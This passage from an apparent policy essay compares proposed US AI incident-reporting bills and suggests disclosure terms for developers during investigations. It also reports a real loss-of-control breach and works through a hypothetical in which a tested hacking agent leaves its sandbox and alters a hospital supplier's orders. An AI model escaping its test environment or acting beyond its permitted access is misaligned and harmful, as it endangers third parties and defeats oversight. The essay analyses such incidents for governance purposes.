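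The third proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make developers report serious incidents to the Commerce Department but would not create an investigator. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The fourth is the outline by Arnold and Llerena. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, they propose that investigations open only when clear triggers are met and stay limited to the incident, and that one agency take priority over others.

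| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | FRONTIER Act | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party status for companies | None mentioned | None mentioned | Does not arise | None mentioned |
| Confidentiality | Anonymised reports of near misses | Rules to protect sensitive material | Only staff who need an incident report may see it | Legal protection for some information |
| Public reports before the final one | None mentioned | None mentioned | None, only a yearly anonymised summary | None mentioned |
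| Limits on the investigators' public comments | None mentioned | None mentioned | No specific rule | None mentioned |
| Limits on the company's public comments | None mentioned | None mentioned | No rule on comments about incidents | None mentioned |

The entries for the first two bills come from published summaries, and the bills may contain more. Still, the same gaps appear in an older, more detailed draft, CISA's 2023 *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. It would have required board members from outside government to sign non-disclosure agreements, but it put no limits on what a company could say and provided for no interim reports. The finished report would have gone to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have shared all or part of it with the public.

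### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act would require more incident reports than California's SB 53. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify, though the bill does not define "loss of control". A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

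But its ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only statements that a developer knows are inaccurate, and only those in the "transparency report" published with a new model. A misleading press release about an incident would not break it.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53 among the laws they have in mind. Congress could therefore weaken the main AI-specific rule on what developers say, although general consumer protection law would still apply. In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one. She had not published new bill text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

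The bill offers a good model for outside evaluators. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures. The organisation would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any important limit on its access. The developer could demand confidentiality only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. METR's terms were looser, and OpenAI saw and commented on the report before anyone else did. The bill's terms apply to regular assessments, but Congress could extend them to incidents.

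Two other bills show how an incident could fall outside a reporting law. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But it applies only to incidents that occur outside structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it.

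Moran's other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report an incident and mostly bar the government from using a report against the company that filed it. The reports would be exempt from public records law, but the Commerce Department would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each one, within 48 hours if the danger was continuing. Any of those members could mention a report in a congressional debate without being sued for it.

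### Terms for a party agreement

Congress could fill these gaps by letting a developer join the investigation as a party, as manufacturers join the NTSB's, on terms that suit AI. The terms might be these:

- The developer may warn people at any time without approval, and sends the board a copy.
- It may publish facts from its own records once the board has the same records, and it says what it has not yet checked.
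- It does not publicly explain the cause or assign fault until the board reports or six months pass, whichever comes first.
- The board confirms the investigation within two days, publishes the verified facts within 30, and gives an update at least every three months.
- Outside evaluators publish their own conclusions. The developer may ask for redactions to protect security or trade secrets, the evaluators mark each one, and the board settles disputes.

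The six-month limit exists because a board may never report. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A company that had promised to stay silent until the board published its findings would have had to wait indefinitely.

### Four objections

The free speech objection is strong against a law that simply forbids a developer to explain its own conduct, because American courts distrust such bans as they do gag orders. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not permanently forbid a reporter to reveal his own grand jury testimony, since he knew the information before he testified. A developer likewise has its logs before any investigation starts.

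An agreement is safer because the company can refuse to sign. It can still be unfair, because a developer that has promised not to argue about fault could not respond if a senator called it reckless on the third day of an investigation. The rules for lawyers let them answer damaging publicity that their side did not start, and an AI agreement could let developers do the same, as long as they only state facts.

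An investigator could also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it examines. Relatively few people can interpret the behaviour of the newest models, and many of them have worked for the developers. Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing in September that AI companies should not write the industry's regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Letting them help investigate their own incidents carries a similar risk. The 2023 draft barred outside members from matters in which their employers had a financial interest, and from voting on subpoenas. These safeguards would help prevent capture of the board's members, but its staff would still need the developer's engineers to explain the logs.

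Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for aviation. Airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so a report on a crash is still useful two years later. A report on an AI model may arrive after the developer has replaced the model. The 30-day factual report would help, but some of these reports would be thin or mistaken. METR, for example, was still correcting its reading of OpenAI's logs on its third visit.

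The last objection is that the penalties are weak, since shutting out a developer that holds the evidence would hardly hurt it. A better penalty could build on the 2023 draft, which would bar regulators from using volunteered information to take action against the company that supplied it, and would make the submission mostly inadmissible in court. Subpoenaed information would not get the same protection. If a company broke its agreement, a board could withdraw this protection from anything the company handed over afterwards. Withdrawing it from earlier submissions too would make companies reluctant to volunteer anything.

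### A worked example

Suppose that on 4 May a company called Pellworth is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent leaves the test and enters the ordering system of Medlow, which supplies drugs and equipment to hospitals. There is a board with the powers Markey proposes, and Pellworth has signed an agreement on the terms above. The regulator enforces consumer protection law and can sue.

| Day | Speaker | Statement | Kind |
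|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Developer | "An agent we were testing entered Medlow's ordering system on 4 May. Hospitals should phone Medlow to confirm any order placed since then." | Verified fact and protective warning |
| 2 | Regulator | "We are looking into the intrusion at Medlow and have told Pellworth to keep its records." | Confirmation that an investigation exists |
| 2 | Board | "We have opened a safety investigation. We will publish the facts we have verified by 3 June." | Confirmation that an investigation exists |
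| 10 | Developer | "Our customers use this model too. Anyone who has connected it to an ordering system should have a person approve each change." | Protective warning |
| 10 | Regulator | "We have sent Pellworth a demand for documents. We have not decided whether it broke the law." | Confirmation that an investigation exists |
| 10 | Board | "Companies that test agents' hacking skills should check today that their test machines cannot reach the internet." | Protective warning |
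| 30 | Developer | "We have given the board the agent's complete logs. We now run hacking tests on machines with no internet connection." | Verified fact |
| 30 | Regulator | "Our inquiry is separate from the board's and is continuing." | Confirmation that an investigation exists |
| 30 | Board | "The agent logged in with a password that Medlow had posted online by mistake and has since replaced. It changed nine orders, and Medlow cancelled all nine before delivery." | Verified fact |
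| 150 | Developer | "We have now checked all our tests since January and found one more intrusion, on 12 April. We have told the company affected." | Verified fact |
| 150 | Regulator | "We sued Pellworth today, alleging that it misled customers about its testing. Pellworth denies this, and no court has ruled on it." | Judgement of fault, as an allegation |
| 150 | Board | "When we repeated the test, the agent mostly left it on tasks it could not solve. This may explain the intrusion, but we are still testing other explanations." | Provisional explanation |

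On day 2, Pellworth does not know why its agent left the test, but hospitals only need the date, which tells them which orders to check. Pellworth warns its customers separately on day 10, because the agent may or may not behave the same way in their systems as it did in the test. It would be better to send this warning on day 2 if Pellworth already knows which model the agent was running on.

The board can issue its day 10 warning once it learns that Pellworth's test machines were connected to the internet. It can do so even if the connection later proves unrelated to the intrusion, because other developers can check their own connections in an afternoon. On day 30 the board can mention the exposed password because Medlow has replaced it. If Medlow had not, the board should say only that the agent used a valid login.

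The board is right to make its day 150 statement before its final report, because it has repeated the test and gives its evidence, and because other developers run similar tests every week and could learn from the result. The NTSB would save the statement for the final report, and the Tempe and Microsoft cases show why. A board that had only read the agent's logs should wait.

The regulator's first three statements are rightly dull. The regulator accuses Pellworth only when it files a complaint that Pellworth can answer in court. On day 150, Pellworth voluntarily discloses a second intrusion. A company's lawyers might advise against this, but the owner of the other system needs to know, and Pellworth would look worse if the board found the intrusion first.

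Each speaker could also get it badly wrong:

| Speaker | Bad sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, day 2 | "The agent was just trying to finish its test, and no patients were ever at risk." | Nobody has studied the agent's reasoning yet. Pellworth also cannot know what hospitals did with the changed orders. |
| Regulator, day 10 | "Pellworth's recklessness put patients in danger, and we will make it pay." | The regulator has only just asked for the documents. Pellworth could later cite the remark as evidence of prejudgement. |
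| Board, day 30 | "We have found no evidence that Pellworth did anything wrong." | The board was looking for causes, so it had not looked for wrongdoing. Readers would take the sentence as clearing Pellworth. |

The board's mistake is the easiest to make, because the sentence may be true and sounds fair.

### Who could enforce this today

Nobody could enforce all of these terms in December 2026. No board exists to offer a party agreement, and unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, but members would have to reintroduce the other bills in January, when Democrats take control.

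Regulators can already punish misleading statements, but not premature ones. The FTC and state attorneys general could have acted against Pellworth's claim about patients if it had misled customers, but not against its theory about the agent's motive just because it came too early.

The quickest route is for a large developer to put terms like these in its own safety framework, which California's attorney general can enforce. The fine would have little effect on a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that it had broken its commitments might. The weakness is that the company writes the commitments and can change them.

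A settlement would be harder to escape because a judge could enforce it. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI ends in one, the state could require the company to notify victims by a deadline, keep its logs, and let outside evaluators publish their findings without the company editing them. The FTC could require the same terms, and its orders often last 20 years. But settlements can take years to reach and bind only the company that signs.

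Criminal law gives prosecutors less leverage for now. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that existing law may offer no clear-cut way to hold companies responsible for what their agents do. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents they knew, or should have known, were capable of it. The bill would give prosecutors more leverage, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to say nothing about an incident.

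In Europe, the Commission has strong powers over what a developer tells it, but much weaker ones over what the company tells the public.

Customers and outside evaluators can act without a new law. A hospital supplier that buys AI software can require a 48-hour warning in the contract and sue if it doesn't get one, though this would not have helped Medlow, which was not Pellworth's customer. An evaluator can refuse to work unless it may publish its own conclusions and mark every redaction. METR obtained some of these terms from OpenAI, which wanted a credible outsider to examine the breach. Evaluators have this leverage only while the developer wants their name on a report, and another evaluator might accept worse terms.
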